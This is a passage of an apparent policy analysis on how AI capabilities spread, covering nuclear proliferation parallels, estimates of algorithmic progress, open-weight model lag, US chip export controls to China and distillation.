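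These timings are an imperfect test because both countries were poor after the war and spent much of the time building the factories that produce bomb material. There is also contrary evidence from the 1960s, when an American weapons laboratory asked a few newly qualified physicists with no access to secrets to design a bomb, and experts judged the result credible. But nobody built or tested the design, and tacit knowledge should matter most in making things work.

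Better support comes from two cases in which organisations lacked people with experience of the work. In the 2000s the United States found that it no longer knew how to make Fogbank, a secret material used in its warheads. It had kept few records, and almost everyone who had made the material had retired or left. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the problem had added $69 million to the cost of refurbishing the warheads and at least a year to the schedule. Libya had plenty of documents but no experience in using them. It bought designs and thousands of components from Khan's network, yet still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up the programme in 2003.

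*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces the centrifuge from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then, through Khan's network, to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The four countries that received it had very different results. Those that succeeded spent years training their own engineers on the machines, which Libya never managed to do.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. MacKenzie and Spinardi show that skill is difficult to transfer, while most of the countries Kemp studied developed it themselves by working on a fairly simple machine. Tacit knowledge delays a newcomer by the time it takes to learn it. That delay is long if the technology is difficult and the engineers are inexperienced, and it shrinks as a country's general industry improves.

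*Botching the Bomb* (2012), by the political scientist Jacques Hymans, raises a puzzle for Kemp. By Hymans's count, all seven countries that launched a dedicated weapons programme before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that launched one later, only three succeeded, and they took about 17 years. If technology were the main obstacle, the later programmes should have been quicker. Hymans mostly blames bad management by dictators who bullied their scientists. Sanctions, secrecy and the loss of foreign help may also have contributed. Miller's selection effect would also have left a worse-run group of states in the later period, because the better-connected ones had stayed out.

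Kemp's and Miller's findings are consistent. The ability to enrich uranium spread in the same decades in which the number of new weapons programmes fell, and countries such as Japan, Germany and Brazil have centrifuges but no bomb. Most states that could build one evidently don't want it enough to accept the consequences, so restraint can continue even after the know-how has spread. But this applies only to states that can be persuaded, and Kemp's findings make a single determined state with a small hidden plant the most worrying case.

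### Uranium, chips and model weights

Leading AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, slow to make and detectable. They may be even harder to produce, because they depend on a few companies whose skills took decades to develop and which governments with enormous budgets have struggled to reproduce. Partly because of this tacit knowledge, chipmaking today looks more like Oak Ridge than like Kemp's cafeteria. Controls on chips are therefore in a stronger position now than controls on centrifuges were by the 1980s.

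Model weights have no nuclear equivalent. The drawings that Khan brought home still left Pakistan with years of work, and in Libya they led to nothing. A stolen copy of a model works as well as the original immediately, provided the thief has enough chips to run it, because the file already contains the results of the developers' skill. Training the next model still requires experienced people, so the need for tacit knowledge is a much stronger barrier to training frontier models than to using stolen ones. That barrier could weaken if AI systems learned to do those people's work, since their know-how could then be copied too.

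Algorithmic progress might reduce the need for large numbers of chips, much as the centrifuge reduced the need for enrichment plants as large as Oak Ridge's. Centrifuges made uranium enrichment, the most difficult step in making a bomb, small enough for a small country to afford and hide. They stayed useful for decades because the bomb's requirements did not change. The AI frontier, however, keeps advancing, and better methods help the leaders as well as the developers trying to match them. The nuclear comparison is therefore closest for a fixed danger, such as a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

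Inspectors would also find some AI projects harder to define than a weapons programme. Enrichment to 90 percent has few civilian uses, but a data centre training a dangerous model can look the same as one training a harmless model. Inspectors could at least weigh the missing Iranian uranium if Iran let them in.

All four states described above were much weaker than their main opponents. Great powers got the bomb whatever their rivals did, and the United States considered attacking China's programme in the 1960s but held back. The record therefore offers little evidence that a superpower can be stopped. Miller's findings add little support, since neither the United States nor China depends on the other for protection. His results are more encouraging about deterring smaller states. A country that relies on foreign chips, cloud services and security guarantees has a lot to lose, and its suppliers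 can see much of what it is doing, as they can with a country that imports nuclear fuel.

Giving up their nuclear weapons programmes did South Korea and Taiwan little economic harm. They kept their nuclear power stations and grew rich. A state that gave up frontier AI might fall behind in business, medicine and ordinary defence, unless the agreement let it use other countries' models. That would make the bargain harder to accept than the nuclear one. The 2015 nuclear deal is a hopeful precedent, though, because it let Iran keep part of what it wanted.

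A delay could also matter more in AI development than it did for Iran. Six extra months mattered little to the balance between Iran and its enemies, since Iran had long been within a year of a bomb and had chosen not to build one. The same delay could decide which of two AI developers came first if they were only a few months apart.

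## Measurements of how fast algorithmic knowledge spreads

How long a chip shortage delays an AI project depends on how fast algorithms improve. Researchers estimate this rate by choosing a level of performance and tracking the compute needed to reach it over time. If a model takes 100 units of compute to train one year and an equally good model takes 25 the next, the compute requirement has fallen by a factor of four. Let g be this annual factor.

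In one of the earliest measurements, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown reimplemented 15 popular image recognition models in 2020 and found that matching AlexNet, a landmark model from 2012, took 44 times less compute than it had originally, a halving about every 16 months. *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a paper from the research organisation Epoch AI, points out that such a result depends on the level of performance the researchers pick. An old design can reach an easy level with more compute alone, so better methods appear to have contributed little. It might need an impossible amount of compute to reach a hard level, in which case better methods appear responsible for nearly all the improvement.

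*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. That makes g about 2.8, which most people round to 3. The paper treats training compute as roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) multiplied by the amount of training data, so methods that halve both cut the compute to a quarter. The data run from 2012 to 2023 and cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. They leave out post-training, the later refinement that has produced much of the recent improvement.

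### Catching up and advancing the frontier

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) distinguishes catch-up from frontier algorithmic progress. Catch-up progress is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability level falls once someone has reached it. Frontier progress is how quickly better methods help the leading developers reach new levels.

Catch-up progress is easier to measure than frontier progress, because researchers need only release dates, test scores and estimates of compute. To measure frontier progress, they must estimate what an old method would have achieved with far more compute than anyone gave it. They usually do this by training a series of small models with the old method and extrapolating.

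Catching up to the frontier is probably faster than advancing it, because followers know that the goal is possible, can read about some of the leader's methods, and can use distillation. The speed of catching up also matters more for containing a fixed danger, such as a model that can help someone make a biological weapon, because it determines how soon weaker actors can afford such a model. The speed of frontier progress matters more for when such a model first appears.

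### Estimates of the annual factor

MIRI analyzed models released from 2023 to 2025 using the Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. For each of a series of scores on the index, MIRI identified the models that had reached that score with less training compute than any before them, then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute was falling. The median across the scores was a sixteenfold fall each year. An average that gave more weight to the scores with better data was almost sixtyfold.

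These lines rest on very few models, often between two and eight, and MIRI found annual rates ranging from twofold at one score to thirty thousandfold at another. Two models in Epoch AI's data show how so few points can produce an extreme rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, took an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Three months later, DeepSeek's updated R1 model equalled its overall score with an estimated 4.0 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as much. At that pace, the compute needed to reach this score would fall nearly four thousandfold in a year. It is much more likely that DeepSeek was already more efficient than Anthropic, or that Anthropic had used more compute than this score required.

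Errors in the compute estimates also push the result upwards, because the method selects the model that appears to have used the least compute. Early versions of MIRI's analysis gave rates of about 200-fold until its author corrected a few wrong entries. More recent models may also score well partly because their developers trained them for these tests. Many of them reason at length before answering, which reduces the compute needed for training but increases the compute needed for each answer.

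One critic first blamed the high rates on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, but withdrew this objection when a new calculation without them still gave a median of 16. The critic still thought the method exaggerates, but agreed that threefold is too low a rate for catching up. MIRI's author expected someone to match DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a model from a year earlier, by September 2026 with a twentieth of its training compute, and the critic similarly expected about a thirteenth. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt its index so that companies cannot train on most of the test, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. This should make future scores more trustworthy, but it also makes these forecasts harder to settle.

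Ho and colleagues tried the same direct method in an appendix to a 2025 paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. According to MIRI, they found a median of about tenfold a year, with estimates ranging from 2-fold to 400-fold, and considered the method quite unreliable. MIRI replies that the method Ho and colleagues prefer depends heavily on 12 models from three related families, which is not a much firmer basis.

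Other evidence favours lower rates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, or threefold to fourfold progress a year. They come from the result for 2012 to 2023, an informed guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a study of falling prices for AI services. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measure different things and one is a guess.

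Epoch AI's essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews estimates of algorithmic progress, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Its author's best guess is tenfold a year, including post-training. The essay also describes a weakness in some of the more elaborate statistical models, which assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have made one paper's estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

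| Estimate | Basis | Annual factor g | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model, pre-training only | About 3 | Data end in 2023 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 appendix | Fitted lines at fixed levels | About 10 | 2 to 400 |
| MIRI, 2025 | Fitted lines at fixed levels | 16 or 60, depending on the average | Author's overall view is 20, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 200 |
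| Epoch AI essay | Judgement from several studies | 10 | 80 percent range of 2 to 50 |

A government that wants to contain a fixed capability should probably plan for a factor of ten or twenty. The historical figure of three leaves out most of what followers now do to catch up. The evidence for sixty is too fragile to make it the central estimate, but relying on a policy that would fail at sixty is a considerable risk.

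### Gains that depend on scale

These figures may also mislead if they represent efficiency gains as equal for all developers. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods and found that some improvements save far more compute in large projects than in small ones.

Their main example is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, to transformers. Epoch AI reports that a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations matched an LSTM that used 6.3 times as much compute. At thirty times that scale, the saving was 26-fold. If this trend held at all scales, a developer with a hundredth of another's compute would get only about a seventh of the other's saving.

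Gundlach and colleagues estimate that most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes of this kind: the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Leading developers were increasing their training compute about fourfold a year, so they kept getting more out of the same two ideas. Bigger budgets, rather than a steady flow of inventions, may therefore explain most of the progress.

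This would help containment, since a group that can't afford a large training run would miss most of the benefit of published methods. Chip controls would also be more effective than they appear, because a developer with fewer chips would use each one less efficiently.

The evidence is limited, however. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments with at most 10¹⁸ operations and extrapolated to 10²³, which is 100,000 times more. Their large savings also apply at a scale that is no longer very large. Epoch AI estimates that training several Chinese open-weight models took between 4 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ operations each, around fifty times 10²³. A well-funded company or a medium-sized state would therefore get these gains, though a university or a terrorist group might miss them.

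Better data also accounts for a good part of recent progress, and it can help small developers as much as large ones. Epoch AI notes that models improved in the year before its essay even though training compute grew little, which is hard to explain by scale. Distillation can also save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the original model's abilities with 3 percent of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original.

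### How long a control delays an actor

The annual factor makes it possible to convert a rise in cost into a delay. Suppose a dangerous capability costs K today, so that after t years it costs K/gᵗ. An actor with a fixed budget R can afford it once that figure falls to R. If a control multiplies the actor's costs by m, the actor has to wait until mK/gᵗ falls to R. Solving for t in each case and subtracting gives the extra wait:

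T = ln m / ln g

Here ln is the natural logarithm. K and R cancel out, so the control delays rich and poor actors by the same amount, although rich actors reach the capability earlier with or without the control.

| Annual factor g | Delay if costs double | Delay if costs rise tenfold | Delay if costs rise a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
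| 10 | 3.6 months | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
| 16 | 3.0 months | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 2.0 months | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

A control that raises costs a hundredfold causes only twice the delay of one that raises them tenfold, though it is probably far more than twice as hard to enforce. The choice of g affects the delay about as much as the strictness of the control. A tenfold rise causes a delay of more than two years at the historical rate, but less than seven months at MIRI's highest figure. If small developers miss the gains that depend on scale, their g is lower and the delay is longer. Epoch AI converts the results of Gundlach and colleagues into a factor of 2.23 a year, at which the delay from a tenfold rise would be 2.9 years.

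The formula assumes that compute makes up nearly all of the cost. A project that also needs scarce engineers or secret data will become affordable more slowly than the table implies, but a control on chips will raise its total cost by less than m.

It also assumes that the actor's budget and the price of chips stay the same. If the actor doubled its budget every year, the delay from a tenfold rise at g = 6 would shrink from 1.3 years to 0.9. Cheaper chips would also shorten the delay.

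The value of m may also change. Smugglers and new suppliers tend to reduce it, while a ban on each new generation of chips could raise it. Suppose g is 3 and an actor needs a capability that costs nine times its budget. Without controls, it would wait two years. A control that permanently doubled its costs would add less than eight months. If the control instead doubled costs at first and that multiple then grew by 50% a year, it would add nearly 2.2 years, for a total wait of almost 4.2. A control that keeps raising costs is therefore much more useful than one that starts strong and then weakens.

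Finally, the dangerous level has to stay fixed. That is a reasonable assumption for help with biological weapons, but in a race between great powers the level rises because each wants to be ahead of the other. A constant handicap then keeps the weaker side about T behind for as long as the handicap lasts, even though both sides keep improving. Chip controls might therefore be better at preserving a lead over a rival than at preventing access to an old capability.

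### How far open-weight models lag behind

Open-weight models provide a more direct measure of how fast capabilities spread, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Analysts usually measure the lag as the number of months between a closed model first reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year, according to an August 2025 estimate.

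Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures cyber abilities separately. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, put the lag of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, at six to seven months. Barry used different tests, so this doesn't necessarily mean that the gap has widened.

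The newest general figures show a shorter lag for the best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated on 3 December that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the proprietary frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Measured lags can differ widely even for a single model. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in June 2026, and at least three groups compared it with earlier closed models. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index.

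| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Long simulated network attacks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The lag was longest on AISI's simulated attacks, which require sustained planning and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI considers this result weaker evidence than its short-task result because it has fewer simulations than tasks. But a real attack is more like the simulations than the short tasks, so the shorter lags may understate the practical gap.

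Developers can also train a model to do well on public tests. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored about 6 points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, but 36 points below it on PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private. Training for the public test may explain some of this difference, though PortBench may simply be harder. *How far behind are open models* found a similar pattern across two separate sets of tests, with public ones understating the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference could come from outside companies hosting open-weight models badly during testing.

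Another problem is that analysts can calculate a lag only after an open-weight model has caught up with some earlier level. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI warned in July that its four-to-seven-month figure does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those advances. In a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the strongest open-weight model so far but still far behind the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

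Measured lags can also overstate the practical gap, especially for someone who intends harm. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse and ban the user, but someone with an open-weight model can remove its safeguards and run it privately. A slightly weaker model without safeguards may be more useful to an attacker than a stronger one that has them.

Open-weight models are also cheaper to run. AISI estimates that a long attempt at one of its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the frontier, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

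These releases also limit how well controls on training work against small groups. By the formula, a tenfold rise in cost delays a group by a year if g is 10. But if a company publishes the weights of an equally capable model after six months, the group can download them instead of training its own model. To keep a capability from spreading to small actors, governments therefore have to restrain the few well-funded developers that can reproduce it and might publish it.

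### Whether the leaders' head start helps defenders

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of greater compute efficiency. The access effect is that more actors can afford a given capability. The performance effect is that an actor with a given amount of compute can build a better model than before.

Suppose a leader has 100 units of compute and a follower has 10, and methods become ten times more efficient. The follower can now match what the leader achieved before, while the leader can train a model that would once have taken 1,000 units. Because the leader stays ahead in this way, Pilz, Heim and Brown expect the developers with the most compute to discover dangerous capabilities first. They want those developers to test for such capabilities, share what they learn and release models responsibly, so that society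 has time to prepare before others catch up.

This time is easy to estimate if both sides have equally good methods, because the leader's compute advantage then acts like the multiplier m. A leader with ten times the follower's compute is a year ahead if g is 10. The lead is longer if the follower copies the leader's methods only after a delay, and it may be shorter if the follower trains on the leader's outputs.

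AISI makes the same case for cybersecurity, describing the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A company can use a closed model to find weaknesses in its own software and repair them within weeks. Four to seven months is enough for some of that work, if the company has access to the model from the start.

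Many organisations will not finish in time, because users install updates late and some old equipment never gets them. Attackers can also learn from the fixes. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the updates. A head start therefore helps most if defenders can get fixes to users quickly.

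Biological defences take longer because governments need years to build vaccine factories or improve the ventilation of public buildings. A lead of a few months therefore makes little difference unless governments began the work before the dangerous model existed. More advanced AI might speed up the research, but it could do less to shorten construction or clinical trials.

The leader's advantage also loses its value if a capability has a ceiling. Once a freely available model can give someone all the help they need to make a weapon, a better model elsewhere reduces the danger only if defenders can use it to detect the attack or limit the damage. The argument assumes that the leader is willing to protect others. If the leader is itself the determined actor, the performance effect gives it the dangerous capability before anyone else has a comparable model to use in defence.

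Even a modest control on followers can be worth having when the lead is short. If g is 10, a new measure that doubled the costs of the companies behind the best open-weight models would delay them by 3.6 months, nearly doubling a four-month lead. The extra time would do little for a vaccine programme, but it could allow a hospital or a water company another round of repairs.

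## Field evidence from chip export controls and action against distillation

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy. This is the largest real test of raising costs for a capable state, one with the money, engineers and factories to continue without American permission. Imposing costs was one aim from the start. Shortly before the first rules, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that export controls could "impose costs on adversaries". Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production* (2022) reports that he also wanted the largest possible lead in advanced chips, whereas earlier policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead.

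### The rules from 2022 to late 2026

The first rules covered advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment. A year later the Commerce Department added a limit on performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), this limit was meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a banned one. The department also extended the controls to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries and adopted a presumption of denial for licences to China.

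Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, offered the Chinese market a weaker chip, the H20, that complied with the earlier limits. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for it, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The government cleared the H20 for sale again a few months later. In December 2025 President Trump allowed approved Chinese customers to buy the H200, a much more capable chip. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped selling China the H200, while withholding newer chips, would slow its effort to replace American suppliers.

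According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), these sales required testing in the United States, carried a 25 percent tariff, and were capped at half the quantity shipped to American customers. By May 2026 Washington had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. The companies held back after guidance from Beijing, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. The Chinese government wanted them to use domestic chips and reportedly suspected that the American ones had hidden vulnerabilities.

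By November, about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia had sold China $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related chips in one quarter, but then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

Chinese developers could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to limit this. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that gives Chinese companies more computing power than roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which the United States has restricted since 2022. Exporters also need licences for exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with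 exceptions for some American companies. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission to continue.

The same rule withdrew the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that nobody had enforced. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the withdrawal also removed a control on exporting model weights.

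The new limits on renting may face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department's export control bureau had advised that its regulations did not cover the sale of computing capacity, and had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it the power to regulate such sales. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the bureau's authority. A data centre that expects a court to strike the rule down has less reason to obey it.

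### What the controls have cost Chinese developers

The United States has about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China has about 14 percent, according to a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites these figures and puts the average lag of Chinese models since 2023 at about seven months. The earlier delay formula gives a lag of about eight months for a five-to-one disadvantage in compute if g is 10, which is roughly consistent with that average. But a country's total capacity is a poor guide to the size of its biggest training run, and China would probably have had less compute than the United States even without controls.

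Chinese developers have complained of shortages. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. The most detailed recent evidence is in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, which draws on people who spoke to Reuters anonymously. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, rents its computing power and prefers overseas providers. It released a major model every six months from July 2025 to July 2026. One person said the company expected the interval to at least double if it lost all overseas access, because capacity within China could not fill the gap. In that case, its next flagship model might arrive around mid-2027.

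Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but fell behind. One source expected the new rule to delay it into 2027. The rule cannot explain most of the delay so far, because it had been in force for only about a week. The source partly blamed American companies' defences against distillation for the delay. Meanwhile, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4. Z.ai claims that the model's new design lets it match models about three or four times its size.

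These accounts are useful but weak evidence. The sources are anonymous, and the longest delays are forecasts that assume overseas access ends completely. Moonshot is already looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

The effect also varies between companies. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres, while other developers train on a mix of Nvidia and domestic chips. Z.ai and DeepSeek have worked with Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to build systems around its processors. Triolo calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether such systems can stay reliable through a long training run.

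China's domestic output has been small compared with its needs. Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three times that number of H200s were later waiting in Hong Kong. The H200 is also better than the domestic chips Chinese developers can get.

### Smuggled chips and the penalties for smuggling

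Estimates of chip smuggling vary widely. In a 2025 study for CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. Buyers there were paying about 50 percent more than American buyers for servers containing the chips.

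A 50 percent rise in cost delays a developer by about two months if g is 10. If Chinese companies could buy as many smuggled chips as they wanted at that price, the controls would have very little effect. The number of chips smuggled therefore matters more than their price. The median estimate for a year of smuggling is less than a quarter of the number of H200s held in Hong Kong, so US and Chinese government decisions about legal sales can affect China's supply more than a year of smuggling does.

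An American official also said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation than the H200. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used such servers in Thailand. Both claims remain allegations.

People who wilfully break American export controls face up to 20 years in prison, and the government can impose a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

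Suppose a smuggler buys servers for $100 million and sells them in China for $150 million. If he risks only a fine of twice the purchase price, the trade stops being worthwhile when his chance of having to pay exceeds one in four. The possibility of prison lowers that threshold, but a smuggler beyond the reach of American courts may ignore both penalties. His real chance of getting caught is unknown because nobody knows how many shipments escape detection. The developer that ends up with the chips usually pays a higher price but isn't punished, so these prosecutions deter smugglers more than they deter the determined developers who buy from them.

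### Whether scarcity slows China or makes it more efficient

The benefits of the controls are disputed. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser quoted in Just Security, says the shortage of advanced chips is the main thing preventing China from overtaking the United States. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) argues that China has narrowed the gap since the controls began, perhaps because they forced it to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient industry and give its models away.

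In support, Graylin and Rosenwasser cite usage data from OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to many companies' models. Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. These figures are good evidence that the models are popular and cheap, but they don't show that scarcity made them so. They are also compatible with a serious chip shortage, because a developer without enough chips to serve the world's customers can still win users by publishing its weights and letting other companies run the model.

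Evidence from an older policy supports both sides. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) cites a study by Ernest Liu, Yingyi Liu, Alexey Makarin and Xuan Wen of the "China Rule", a set of American export controls introduced in 2007. Imports of the controlled goods fell in the short term, but the affected Chinese firms and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies. Stout concludes that export controls gain time at best. However, more patents do not necessarily mean that the firms replaced the imports they had lost, and chips may be harder to replace than the goods in that study.

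The two views make different predictions:

| Development | Prediction if controls mainly slow China | Prediction if controls mainly spur China | Evidence by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington tightens the rules | Lasting delays, especially for developers that rent American chips | Brief delays until substitutes arrive | Moonshot and Z.ai face delays of unknown length |
| Washington offers better chips | Chinese buyers take all they can get | China prefers its own chips | Companies bought some, but Beijing held most back |
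| Huawei improves its systems | They remain inadequate for the largest training runs | Leading models soon train on them | Too early to judge |
| Developers run short of compute | Smaller models and less ambitious releases | New methods that compensate | Z.ai claims such a method for GLM-5.4 |

Graylin and Rosenwasser see Beijing's reluctance to import the H200 as a sign that China is not racing to build AGI, because a country that wanted capability above all else would take the better chip. Beijing may instead have accepted a slower year or two to become independent of a supplier that had repeatedly changed its rules. China's companies and its government may also want different things, since the companies bought some H200s when they could. In either case, the Chinese government's own choice caused part of the country's chip shortage in 2026, which makes it harder to measure what the American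 controls achieved.

Even if the argument about efficiency is right, the gains could take years to outweigh the effect of the controls. Suppose controls make a capability five times as expensive for Chinese developers, but scarcity leads them to improve the efficiency of their methods eightfold a year instead of sixfold. The capability costs them more than it would have without controls for the first 5.6 years, and less after that. If the controls only double the cost, it falls below that level after 2.4 years. American developers can copy any method that China publishes, so China might not gain on them even then. But cheaper methods would also help smaller states and groups, which matters more if the aim is to contain a fixed danger.

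The effect of the export controls is hard to isolate because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. The gap with the United States has narrowed, but China might have taken the lead if the controls had not existed. The gap that remains could reflect American companies' head start and enormous spending on data centres rather than the controls. The restrictions also changed almost every year, and for most of that time Chinese companies could rent abroad the chips they couldn't import. The record is therefore weaker evidence about strict controls than about controls with loopholes.

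The November 2026 rule may allow a better comparison. If losing access to overseas chips slows developers, Moonshot should fall further behind than companies that had already adapted to domestic hardware. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that he expects the gap with leading American models to widen in the near term, but China to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If he is right, both sides of the dispute are partly correct, and the value of the controls depends on whether the dangerous capability is developed before or after China has replaced American chips.

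### What distillation copies

Distillation lets a company with too few chips make up for some of the compute it lacks. The company trains its own model on a stronger model's answers to a large number of questions, and does not need the stronger model's weights or code. It can choose questions that exercise a particular skill, such as programming.

CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes four ways to use the stronger model. It can produce new training examples, show its reasoning step by step, remove errors from existing data, or grade the weaker model's attempts at difficult problems. Grading is most useful when judging an answer takes real ability. For example, only a capable model can tell whether someone has correctly translated a large piece of software into another programming language.

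Distilling an American company's model weakens chip controls because that company's chips produce the training data. Once one Chinese developer has trained a skill into its own model this way, others can distil the skill from that model.

A distilled model still needs its own pre-training, which takes a lot of compute. Chan therefore expects measures against distillation mainly to delay updates to existing models, and limits on rented chips to delay flagship releases. Distillation also doesn't reveal the original model's design or supply the chips needed to serve customers. Just Security cites research suggesting that a distilled model can have substantial abilities but weaker safety restrictions on their use.

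Nobody has measured how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A proper test would require training the same Chinese model twice, once with the copied data and once without. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, even if researchers could get the data. Comparing finished models is inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones on programming and science than on abstract puzzles, which may be because practical skills are easier to copy, but Chinese developers may also have concentrated on those skills because customers pay for them.

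CNAS's argument relies partly on the volume of copied material. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert estimated that these exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, the small units of text that models process. DeepSeek used about 6.4 billion tokens in one stage of training, in which its R1 model learned to imitate good answers. CNAS claims that a third of the copied material, one company's share if all three had equal shares, would exceed this by orders of magnitude, but it would be only 8 to 21 times as large.

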